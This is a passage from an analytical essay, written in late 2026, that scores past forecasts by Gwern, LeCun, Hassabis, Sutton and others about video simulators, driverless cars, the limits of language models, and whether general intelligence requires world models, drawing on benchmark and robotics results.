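Sora lasted another seven months and closed on April 26. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported in March that Sora was using a great deal of computing power that OpenAI wanted for other things. Sora's researchers were supposed to continue with "world simulation research to advance robotics". Shao reports that OpenAI had assumed at the start of the year that models like Sora were the best basis for robots, but changed its mind because of Astra's results. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that the company may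 bring the model back.

The closure is weak evidence about whether the forecast was right, because a good simulator can still be an expensive product. The change of plan for robots is stronger evidence, because OpenAI had both kinds of model, knew them better than any outsider and chose the one that doesn't generate video. Other developers have had more success using simulation for limited purposes. Google DeepMind, for instance, used its video generator Veo to predict which version of a robot policy would do best.

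OpenAI's phrase "a promising path" is too vague to score. It is too early to judge the firmer claim that scaling will turn video generators into general simulators of the physical world.

### Driverless cars

Gwern's 2022 essay made one pessimistic prediction, that "we will see no major progress in self-driving cars" however well robotics began to work, and even if generalist agents and planning with generated video led to data-efficient robots and model-based RL. He argued that cars could not run such large models and needed extreme reliability, and that the established companies were too cautious and too invested in their existing systems to deploy anything new. He thought a "brash" start-up might have to do it instead.

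The two years ended in late May 2024. In spring 2023 Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, was giving the public about 10,000 rides a week with no one at the wheel. By May 2024 it reported more than 50,000 paid rides a week. But what happened to Waymo's main rival, Cruise, supports Gwern's point about reliability. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up on the business.

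The forecast narrowly failed at its due date. A fivefold increase in rides in a year is hard to describe as no major progress, especially for a service that critics had long said would never leave the test stage. The failure was narrow because "major progress" has no agreed threshold, and 50,000 rides a week in a few cities is tiny beside the number ordinary taxis provide.

It looks worse in December 2026. Waymo reported 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 and more than 400,000 in early 2026. Waymo was also the cautious, established company. Rodney Brooks may still be right that driverless taxis won't reach 50 large US cities before 2028, but that prediction is about how fast they spread.

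Gwern also wrote that models might drive beautifully in simulation "but it won't matter". In February 2026 Waymo introduced a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera images and the car's laser distance readings. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout or the weather and test how the driving software responds. This is useful mainly for events too rare or dangerous to wait for, such as a tornado. Waymo had already grown quickly by then, so the world model can't explain its earlier success. It does show how an established company can use a model too large to run in a car.

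### How Gwern marked the forecasts

Gwern later added comments in brackets to both essays. The harshest comment is about his prediction that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to powerful models. He calls this "the most important wrong prediction". ChatGPT's success panicked the companies into giving users that access.

Gwern writes that he doesn't feel bad about this because nobody could have predicted such a moment. That is too generous, because he had also made the same mistake about the same companies in 2020, when he thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. He was better at predicting what networks could do than how businesses would react.

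He also graded some of his other predictions leniently. He predicted that within two years the largest vision models would become robust to images designed to fool them and continual learning would become routine. In his notes, he calls the robustness claim "not yet proven" and says continual learning is well supported by research but unused in practice. On the scale used here, both predictions failed when the two years ended.

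He gives no verdict on self-driving cars. The paragraph's note from 2025 confirms only an aside about Japanese carmakers' loyalty to hydrogen.

His guess about mathematics deserves more credit than he gives it. He wrote that the next surprise might come from there, because automated theorem proving seemed close to a sudden improvement. In his notes he names ChatGPT as the surprise instead. But in July 2024, two months after the deadline, DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they reached gold a year later.

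### Whether reinforcement learning counts as scaling

Critics of the scaling camp reasonably object that if larger models and more text had been enough, developers would not have needed to add RL on checkable problems in late 2024. OpenAI's results illustrate this. GPT-4.5, its largest pretrained model when it was released in February 2025, scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small model trained with RL to reason at length, scored 87.3%.

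Defenders can reply that the camp never limited itself to text prediction. In 2020 Gwern asked whether GPT-3 would lead to models a hundred times larger, used as the backbone of a "MuZero-like learning+planning" agent that practised on thousands of tasks, such as coding. In 2025 he annotated that passage "Roughly, yes." He also lists the recent reasoning models under scaling in *‘RL scaling’ directory*, next to an unattributed remark that to solve a hard problem in RL "you just scale". Sutton's account of Go gives much of the credit to learning by self-play, a form of RL.

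The reply accurately describes what these people wrote, but if every method that benefits from more computation counts as scaling, no successful method could count against the camp. A fairer test, based on Sutton's distinction, is whether a method avoids building in people's own knowledge of the subject. RL on checkable answers mostly passes, since the reward contains nothing about how to solve the problem. It doesn't pass completely, because people design the tasks and the checks, and better ones seem to have produced a substantial part of the recent gains.

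In 2015 Irpan attributed half of the progress towards AGI to computation and half to better ideas. He raised computation's share to 65% in 2020 and to about 80% in January 2024. He calls this kind of estimate a "horrid simplification", and he made the last one before the first reasoning models appeared. More usefully, he describes two alternatives, that scaling is enough or that researchers will hit a limit and need ideas "far from current state-of-the-art methods". Rewarding a language model for correct answers was not far from existing methods, since AlphaGo's developers had already combined imitation and RL in much the same way.

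On that reading, the camp's general claim came true, at least for language models, where simple methods with more computation have brought most of the progress. The narrower claim, that predicting text on a large enough scale would by itself produce human-level reasoning, cannot be judged yet. It may never be settled, because no developer has a reason to spend a thousand times GPT-3's budget on prediction alone when adding RL gives better results for less.

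## Forecasts that language models would stall

Advocates of world models also predicted that language models would stall. Gary Marcus made the bluntest forecast in his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". If he meant that progress was about to stop, the release of GPT-4 a year later showed that he was wrong. LeCun's forecasts are easier to check because he gave an example, an equation and a date.

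### The object on the table

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text, even one as powerful as a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought that no text anywhere explains this obvious fact.

GPT-4 answered such questions easily when it came out in March 2023, and some earlier models may have too. LeCun was probably right that hardly anyone writes the rule down, but novels and accident reports often describe people bumping into tables and spilling drinks. A model predicts those passages better if it has learned what happens to things on a table when the table moves.

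LeCun's forecast failed, although GPT-4 might have learned about tables from pictures, since OpenAI trained it on images as well as text. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because text-only models could already infer that a trophy can be too big for a suitcase. GPT-4 might also have read about LeCun's example, and models do sometimes recite familiar answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a test made of questions that people find easy, 8% of wrong answers came from solving the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepting a false premise (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). But memorising the table answer wouldn't help with a vase on a trolley or a laptop on a train, and current models get those right as well.

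LeCun has since defended the general claim more than the example. When he returned to the podcast in March 2024, he said predicting words "most probably" could not produce a world model, because language contains too little information (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). That is weaker than "never", and he also accepted that a model's contact with reality could come from a simulation.

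He supported the claim by estimating that a language model's training text came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, whereas about 10¹⁵ bytes, 50 times as much, reach a child's visual cortex by the age of four. Ten months later, in a World Economic Forum session at Davos, he put both figures at about 10¹⁴ bytes, because training sets had grown and he had cut his estimate of what the eyes deliver per second to a tenth of the earlier figure. He kept the same conclusion even though the two amounts were now about equal, so the ratio was probably never his main reason for it.

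Fridman raised a better objection, that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may teach a model far more than a byte of video. LeCun replied that most human knowledge comes from dealing with the physical world and has little to do with language. That may be true of people, but it doesn't determine what a machine can learn from their writing.

### Errors that multiply

Since 2023 LeCun has also argued that language models have a mathematical flaw. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

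(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is right about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that developers could not fix this without a major redesign.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are permanent and independent of one another, and that the error rate stays the same. LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption.

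LeCun's first assumption was reasonable when he made the argument. In the 2024 podcast, he compared a language model to a distracted person who answers a question automatically, without planning the answer. Six months later, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before answering. DeepSeek's R1-Zero then became more accurate as its solutions grew longer, whereas under LeCun's equation longer answers should be worse. At Ord's rough figure of 10,000 tokens per attempt, a model that could not repair errors would have to make only about one error per 40,000 tokens to match R1-Zero's 78% on the AIME.

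A small change to the equation shows how much repair matters. If a model that has gone wrong recovers with probability c at each token, then in a long answer it is on course for a share

c / (e + c)

of the time. With e = 0.001 and c = 0.01, an error lasts 100 tokens on average and the share is 91%. It stays at 91% however long the answer gets.

*Humanity's First Exam* provides a check on the other two assumptions. It contains 136 groups of four closely related questions, and each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate how often a model would get a whole group right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The middle column below shows the expected result if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

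| Model | One answer right | All 16 right, if errors were independent | All 16 right, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

Errors clearly cluster. A model gets some questions wrong every time and most of the others right every time. The test is indirect because it uses separate answers rather than tokens within one answer. Small error rates still add up, though more slowly than the equation implies. Opus 5.5 trails Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single answers and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers must be correct.

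The error rate can also change with reasoning effort. Kelly and colleagues ran most models at several effort levels. On mathematical and rule-following questions, Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right 55.1% of the time at low effort and 97.5% of the time at high effort, when it wrote more.

Language models still make mistakes of the kind LeCun described. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model computed the correct result and then wrote a different one. But 111 of the 132 cases came from the smallest models.

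The best evidence in LeCun's favour comes from measured task lengths. In 2025 the evaluation group METR timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. Ord found that the results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for every minute the task would take a person, which produces the same kind of curve as LeCun's equation. An agent that fits this curve and succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks.

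But METR also found that the length of task the best agents could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On LeCun's curve, that length is ln 2 / e, where e is the error rate, so each doubling means the error rate halved. The equation is therefore a fair first description of how any one agent's success falls as tasks get longer, but it was a bad forecast of how later agents would do, and the prediction that developers could not fix the problem was wrong.

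A language model can correct a bad line of algebra, but some mistakes can't be repaired, such as a robot dropping and breaking a plate.

### What the models misread

Extra reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon far less with pictures than with text, raising its score for 16 correct answers on visual questions only from 66.8% to 69.9%. This makes sense if the mistake happens at the start, because once a model has miscounted the mugs in a photograph, any further reasoning uses the wrong number.

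Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path caused 31%, and miscounting objects caused 23%. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, although it was one of the models tested. A second model repeated the classification and put the visual share at 72%.

The 73% figure is less bad than it sounds, because 58% of the questions included an image. By these numbers, a model got image questions wrong at least about twice as often as text questions. The question writers also kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong, so the exam is a poor guide to how often models misread pictures in ordinary use.

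Human and model accuracy were negatively correlated across question types (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for the models. LeCun had cited this pattern on the podcast as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. The paradox is that computers do chess and calculus easily but do poorly at things people do without thinking.

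Other tests from late 2026 found the same weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models to answer intuitive questions about images. It attributed 53% of the failures to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest came from wrong inferences about things the image implied but did not show. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models first tested failed the same 16% of 2,876 visual questions, even with three tries per question.

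LeCun was right that perception would remain harder for these models than language, but the weakness is shrinking, at least in the best models. On the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, got all 16 answers right 73.9% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 90.2% in November. The gap between text and image questions ranged from 8 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 46 for Claude Fable 5.1, so it probably does not come from a limit that all such models share.

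None of these models learned from text alone, so neither their success with images nor their failures show what a model can learn from text. LeCun anticipated part of this in 2024, when he called the visual parts of language models "basically hacks" because developers had not trained them on video to understand the world. His claim was already too sweeping, since Google had included video in Gemini's training from the start.

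### The dishwasher

LeCun also said in 2024 that a ten-year-old can learn in one go to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, and that AI can't. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that includes almost the same task. Language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

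GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded in all 30 episodes of three tasks, which were playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. It succeeded in 31 of the other 70. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

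LeCun's example has therefore held up for nearly three years, a long time for a claim about what AI can't do. Some of the failures may come from having to control the robot through code, since a person doing the same might also drop plates.

Success also depends on how the model is connected to the robot. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained. That fits a weaker version of LeCun's criticism, in which a language model can decide what a robot should do but needs another system to carry it out.

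Results on physical robots are worse than in the simulation but improving quickly. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the robotics company XDOF gave models 16 tasks on a two-armed robot and ran each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra had averaged 19.6%, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%. The newer model could also tie a knot and unfold a T-shirt. No model had unfolded the T-shirt in 143 earlier valid attempts.

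Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) has tracked robot-control systems on five benchmarks since January 2025. In November 2026, language models took the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. The share of tasks that the best system could do at least four times out of five rose from 17% in August 2025 to 25% in August 2026 and 43% by that November. Playground sells evaluations of robot models and so benefits from interest in the field, but XDOF's results point the same way.

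These results support LeCun's description of the problem more than his forecast. Language models are still bad at handling objects, but so are all other AI systems, and in Playground's ranking the systems built specifically for robots are now below language models.

### Five years from Davos

In a World Economic Forum session in January 2025, LeCun gave language models a "shelf life" of three to five years. He said that within five years "nobody in their right mind" would use them any more, at least as the central component of an AI system. Later in the session, he said they would not be around in five years.

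LeCun expected a new kind of architecture to emerge in three to five years, between January 2028 and January 2030, and language models to lose their central place by the end of that period. He apparently also predicted in 2023 that language models had about five years left. If so, that deadline is 2028, and he has since moved it by nearly two years. Each forecast should be judged by its original deadline, because a forecast whose deadline keeps moving can never be proved wrong.

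His later statements are vaguer. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him as saying in May 2025 that just scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI. That claim is much safer because developers had already added RL and could add other things without giving up language models. Fortune (2026) reported that he said at Davos in January 2026 that these models "don't really deal with the real world", and that this was why there were no domestic robots or cars that could drive themselves anywhere. NYU (2026) summarised a newspaper interview from the same month in which he warned of a "dead end". Neither account gives a new deadline.

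Scoring the Davos forecast in 2030 will require a definition of "central component". A reasonable one is the part of a system that interprets a request and decides what to do about it. The forecast will have come true if the leading chatbots, coding agents and robots all use something other than a language model for that job, even if a language model still turns the result into words. It will have failed if a major developer's main product still uses a language model for that job, even one that uses a world model before acting.

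The definition of "language model" could cause more trouble. *Robot-Use Agents*, a blog post about controlling robots with AI, applies the term to agents such as Claude, but notes that they now also work with other kinds of data. In 2030 a defender of the forecast could say that such systems had stopped being language models years earlier. LeCun's own description makes that argument harder to support. He said the replacement would probably not be "generative in the sense that we understand it today", and in 2024 he described a language model as a system that produces one token after another. A system that still works that way should count as a language model, whatever its tokens represent.

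The verdict is "not yet due" because just over three of the five years remain. The forecast looks unlikely so far, since language models have taken on more roles, including in robotics. But three years is long enough for a new architecture to take over. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and it dominated language processing within about three years.

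In the same session, LeCun also predicted that human-level AI would not arrive within two years. That prediction is also not yet due, but it will be in a few weeks, in January 2027. People will probably argue about what counts as human-level, because the best models still can't load a dishwasher, but OpenAI already says that GPT-6 Astra probably marks the start of AGI.

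## The forecast that world models lead to general intelligence

LeCun wants to replace language models with systems that have a world model at their centre, and other prominent researchers also think general intelligence requires a world model. But "general intelligence requires a world model" can mean at least four things:

- Containment: any generally capable agent must have learned, somewhere inside it, how its environment responds to its actions.
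- Separate model: developers must train a distinct component to predict the environment.
- Planning: the agent must use its model while it acts, to compare the likely results of different actions.
- Quickest route: building such models will bring general intelligence sooner than any other approach.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. For example, a driver who brakes by reflex must have learned something about stopping distances, but doesn't imagine the crash first. The claims are easy to confuse because people use "world model" loosely. An August 2026 article on the Chinese site 虎嗅 quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who complains that the term has come to stand for everything current AI lacks.

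### Who holds which claim

Schmidhuber's *On Learning to Think* (2015) describes a world model, which is a neural network that learns to predict and compress everything the agent senses, and a controller, which is a second network that learns to query the model and use its answers. The controller in his earlier designs planned one time step at a time, but the 2015 version can discover shortcuts, or ignore the model if it doesn't help. Schmidhuber proposed this design but did not argue that nothing else could work.

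LeCun believes all four claims. In April 2026 he said of agents that can't predict the consequences of their actions, "It's a very bad way to produce an action" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He also called the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, agrees with LeCun that AGI needs world models but disagrees about how to reach it. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabi says world models are making progress* quotes him as saying that building world models "has always been the plan" for reaching AGI. In Kantrowitz's (2026) interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he called them essential because an agent needs them to plan over long periods. But he was sure that AGI would need "large foundation models as the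 key component" (foundation models are large pretrained models that developers adapt to many uses), and he rejected LeCun's view that these models are a dead end. He expected Google's language, image and video models to converge into a single model, so he apparently doesn't think the world model has to stay separate.

Sutton's position is the most surprising, because the scaling camp treats his essay *The Bitter Lesson* as a founding text. In September 2025 he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that language models can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. He wants agents that learn continually from their own experience and have four main parts: a model of how the world changes, a policy, an estimate of future reward and a way of perceiving the present state. He sees training on human writing as another way of relying on human knowledge, and expects methods that learn from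 experience to overtake it eventually. This argument is consistent with *The Bitter Lesson*, but it conflicts with how most of the essay's admirers have used it.

| | Containment | Separate model | Planning | Quickest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber (2015) | Implied | Yes, in his design | Yes, in a form the agent learns | No clear view |
| LeCun (2022 onwards) | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least in new situations | Yes |
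| Hassabis (2025–2026) | Yes | Apparently not | Yes | Only together with foundation models |
| Sutton (2025) | Yes | Yes, as one of four parts | Yes | Only if the agent learns from experience |

### LeCun's architecture

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals, and proposed a design with six modules. Meta AI had outlined the design four months earlier in *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). If the cup robot used this design, it would take four steps to choose a push.

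1. An encoder turns the camera image into a compact description, s₀. The description keeps what matters for the task, such as where the cup and the mark are, and leaves out the grain of the wood.
2. A predictor estimates how an action a would change the description: sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ, zₜ). The variable z represents whatever the robot can't know, such as whether the cup will catch on a rough patch. Different values of z produce different possible futures.
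3. A cost module gives each predicted state a single number. Part of the cost is fixed, for example a penalty for damage. The rest comes from a critic, a network that learns to predict later costs.
4. An actor searches for the series of actions with the lowest total cost, C(s₁) + C(s₂) + …, over several values of z. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new image and starts again.

Suppose the cost is 1 for each second plus 20 for a spill. A gentle push takes three seconds, so its cost is 3. A hard shove takes one second but tips the cup half the time, so its expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11. The actor therefore chooses the gentle push.

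The two remaining modules are a short-term memory and a configurator, which adjusts the others to the task. Every module is differentiable, so the software can calculate how a small change to any action would change the total cost. It can then improve all the actions together, whereas Finn and Levine's planner tried random ones. So that the robot doesn't have to search before every movement, LeCun also describes a fast mode, in which a policy that has learned to imitate the results of planning chooses actions directly.

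The encoder and predictor learn mostly from video. The encoder turns a clip and the one that follows it into descriptions made of numbers, and the predictor learns to predict the second description from the first. LeCun calls this a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. If the encoder outputs the same description for every clip, the prediction is always perfect but the system has learned nothing, a failure researchers call collapse. One remedy, VICReg, adds penalties that make each number in the description vary from clip to clip and carry different information from the other numbers.

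The most ambitious part is a hierarchy of planning levels. LeCun's example is a cook making crêpes. It is easy to predict that the cook will mix the batter before frying it, but nobody can predict the exact path of the cook's hands for the next ten minutes. An upper level would plan steps such as mixing and frying, and each step would become a goal for the level below, which would plan the movements.

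V-JEPA 2 is a partial version of this design, with one level of planning. People had to supply its intermediate goals, which the upper level would supply in LeCun's plan. In the 2022 outline, LeCun admitted that he had not worked out how to train the critic or the configurator, and that there were "no guarantees of success".

### A theorem about general agents

Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour could come from reacting to it directly. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) tried to settle with a proof whether intelligent agents need a world model.

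Their theorem concerns an agent that can pursue many different goals. A goal may be a series of up to n subgoals, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a fault, or a choice between two such series. For every goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. The theorem states that the agent's choices then reveal the probability P of each result of each action, with an error of at most

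√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 24 percentage points when n is 11, 7.5 points when n is 101 and 2.4 points when n is 1,001. Even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could, the error is at most about 7 points when n is 1,001.

The proof infers the agent's predictions from its choices between goals. To find out how often a hard shove tips the cup, an investigator has the robot choose between tipping it in at most 30 of the next 100 hard shoves and tipping it in more than 30. A competent agent chooses the more likely one. The investigator then moves the threshold until the agent's choice changes. If it changes at 40, the agent behaves as though a hard shove tips the cup about 40% of the time. The proof needs only n goals of this kind.

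The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. It also assumes that the transition probabilities never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last assumption fails in a kitchen, for example, because the agent cannot undo breaking a plate.

Richens and colleagues also ran an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply to them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the environment with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

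The good regulator theorem of 1970 is often said to show that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that, under this theorem, even a policy that takes the same action in every state would count as a model. Their own theorem is much more informative, but it has limits that matter for this forecast.

It proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. It does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, because such an agent can act perfectly without its choices revealing any probabilities. The agent can also be ignorant of rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error for an event with a 1% probability is about 1.5 percentage points, so a competent agent might act as though a 1% danger did not exist.

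The proof relies on goals that amount to bets about probabilities, and anyone who bets well on what will happen must know the odds. One could therefore object, with some justification, that the theorem is nearly circular. But it isn't obvious in advance that an agent's choices alone would be enough to recover the whole environment, or that accuracy would improve with the length of the agent's goals.

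Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, but an agent could satisfy their theorem by learning entirely through model-free RL, without ever being trained to predict its environment. They see the result as a reason to build explicit models, because the agent has to learn one anyway. A developer could equally conclude that building one is unnecessary, because a capable agent will learn one without help. The theorem therefore supports the containment claim and leaves the other three open.

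The containment claim has been proved for finite, fully observable environments. It is too early to judge it for the real world, though it is the most plausible of the four.

### World models inside language models

If the containment claim is right, language models that can do many kinds of tasks should have learned something about how the world works. Researchers have tested this mostly on small networks, where they know exactly what the correct world model would be.

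In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style network on 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's discs by trapping them. The network saw only lists of moves, never a board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01%. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate stayed almost as low when the researchers removed all games with a particular opening move from the training data and tested on those games.

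The researchers then trained a probe, a small second network that predicts the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% for a probe trained the same way on an untrained network. When the researchers altered the first network's internal activity so that a disc appeared to change colour, its predicted moves changed to fit the new board. The first network evidently used its representation of the board to choose moves.

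Richens and colleagues raise two doubts about evidence from probes. The first is that a probe trained on labelled boards might learn part of the world model itself, so it is unclear whether the model is in the network or the probe. Neel Nanda and colleagues reduced this worry in 2023 by showing that a very simple linear probe can recover the board if it is trained to classify pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The second doubt is that a representation of the present state doesn't predict anything. This matters less for Othello, because a researcher can add a possible move to the network's input and use the probe to read the resulting board.

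The best-known evidence on the other side is *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks gave valid routes nearly every time, but their success rate fell to about 67% when the researchers forced detours at about 1% of the turns. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the network's directions contained streets that don't exist, some of which crossed over others at impossible angles.

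Vafa and colleagues also proposed a stricter test of whether a network has a coherent model. The network should accept the same onward journeys after two routes that end at the same junction, and different onward journeys after two routes that end at different junctions. None of the taxi networks did well. An Othello network trained on random games did, but one trained on championship games did not, even though both usually predicted legal moves.

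The training data probably explains the difference. Random games cover far more positions than games between experts, who avoid bad moves. Similarly, the taxi network trained on random wandering formed a better map than those trained on sensible routes. A network that only has to continue good routes can do so with a poor map. This fits the theorem, which applies only to agents that succeed at a wide variety of goals.

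Newer work suggests that networks trained to predict often learn shortcuts. A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argued that the Othello network works out the state of the board with many separate rules of thumb, each for a small part of it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network that predicted the orbits of planets very accurately. When they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and implied different, nonsensical laws for different samples of solar systems.

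The large models of 2026 were trained on far more varied data than any of these networks, and their success with new objects and tasks strongly suggests that they have learned something about how the world works. But the evidence suggests that they have many partial models of it rather than one coherent model, and that these partial models are good where the training data was varied but can fail abruptly elsewhere.

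These partial models shouldn't count as a success for LeCun's 2022 forecast. The forecast was about a component that developers train to predict the results of actions, and he has repeatedly denied that language models have anything equivalent.

### The most general systems of December 2026

The most general AI systems are currently large language models that also handle images and other data, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 family. Their developers publish little about how they train these systems. As far as is publicly known, none of them uses a separately trained model of its environment while it works, and none gained its general abilities by training inside one.

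Google DeepMind would be the most likely exception, given Hassabis's views. Its current chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in a November interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress (summarised in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant that AI systems help researchers design, train and debug the next ones.

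The company's learned simulator is a separate product. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the latest version on October 27. It generates interactive scenes with sound and can keep them consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*. For complicated requests, the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks the request into steps, monitors the scene as Genie generates it, and adjusts the steps if the user intervenes. The language model does the planning and the world model generates the scene, whereas in LeCun's architecture the world model is central to planning.

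TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* quotes Google's claim that exploring simulated environments is "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI", because agents can train and be tested in them. The article is sceptical because a convincing fake world doesn't show that AI understands the real one. That objection doesn't address part of Google's argument, since a simulator can be useful for training agents without understanding anything. A more serious problem is that nobody has yet shown that training in a simulator made a leading general system much more capable.

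Two minutes is also far shorter than the plans that Hassabis wants world models for. His example was a student who spends four years on a degree to get a better job ten years later. To plan that, an agent would need a model that predicts in large, abstract steps, as the upper levels of LeCun's hierarchy would, rather than one that generates video of the whole period. Language is quite good at describing such steps, so language models may have an advantage in the kind of planning that Hassabis thinks they lack.

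Whether these systems refute the separate-model claim depends on what counts as general intelligence. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra probably marks the start of AGI. If it does, the claim has failed, unless OpenAI is keeping a learned environment model secret. Hassabis's definition requires every human cognitive ability, including the creativity to invent a new theory of physics, and he adds physical skills such as playing sport. No system meets that standard, so under it the claim can't be tested yet. The stricter definition suits this forecast better, because LeCun was also talking about human and animal abilities in the physical world. Still, the systems that have come closest to general intelligence did so without a separate world model.

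The planning claim is harder to test because there are several ways to look ahead. Reasoning models often try one approach in writing, notice a problem and try another. Some systems also generate many answers and select the best. LeCun calls this a "very primitive" form of search (LeCun and Manyika) and thinks a system should search through abstract descriptions of the world instead of strings of words. But even primitive search has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, so he was right that answering without search is a serious limitation.

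Planning doesn't require a separate model either. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent that had learned to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, without being given a world model or a planning procedure. They found that the agent had still learned to plan. Its network represented the pushes it was going to make, and altering those representations changed what it did.

An agent can also do some kinds of work without prediction. A coding agent doesn't have to predict exactly what a program will do, because it can run the program, read the error message and undo the change. This is close to Brooks's idea that the world is its own best model. It works when actions take little time and few resources and can be undone, which is often not true of a robot's actions. It is therefore too early to judge the planning claim, which is most likely to hold for physical tasks.

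Language models are well ahead as the quickest route to general intelligence. According to 凤凰网's *“现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026), Hassabis doesn't expect models that improve themselves on text and code to reach AGI alone, because intelligence requires understanding the physical world. He may be right, but world models still wouldn't be the quickest place to start. If AI systems keep taking over research work, as Kavukcuoglu describes, language models could help build whatever world model turns out to be missing. It is too early to judge the claim by Hassabis's definition of AGI, but it looks unlikely, at least in LeCun's version, which treats language models as a dead end.

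### Whether language was the easy part

Supporters of world models can reply that the success of language models shows only that language is easier to model than the physical world. LeCun argues that a model can assign a probability to every possible next word, but not to every possible next frame of a video. In April 2026 he said that AI systems "fool us into thinking they are smart because they manipulate language", but are "completely helpless" in the physical world.

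This reply is somewhat persuasive. Mathematics and programming also use symbols, and a program can often check the answers, so success there doesn't show that the same methods will work for folding laundry. The general idea also predates these results, since Moravec's paradox dates from the 1980s.

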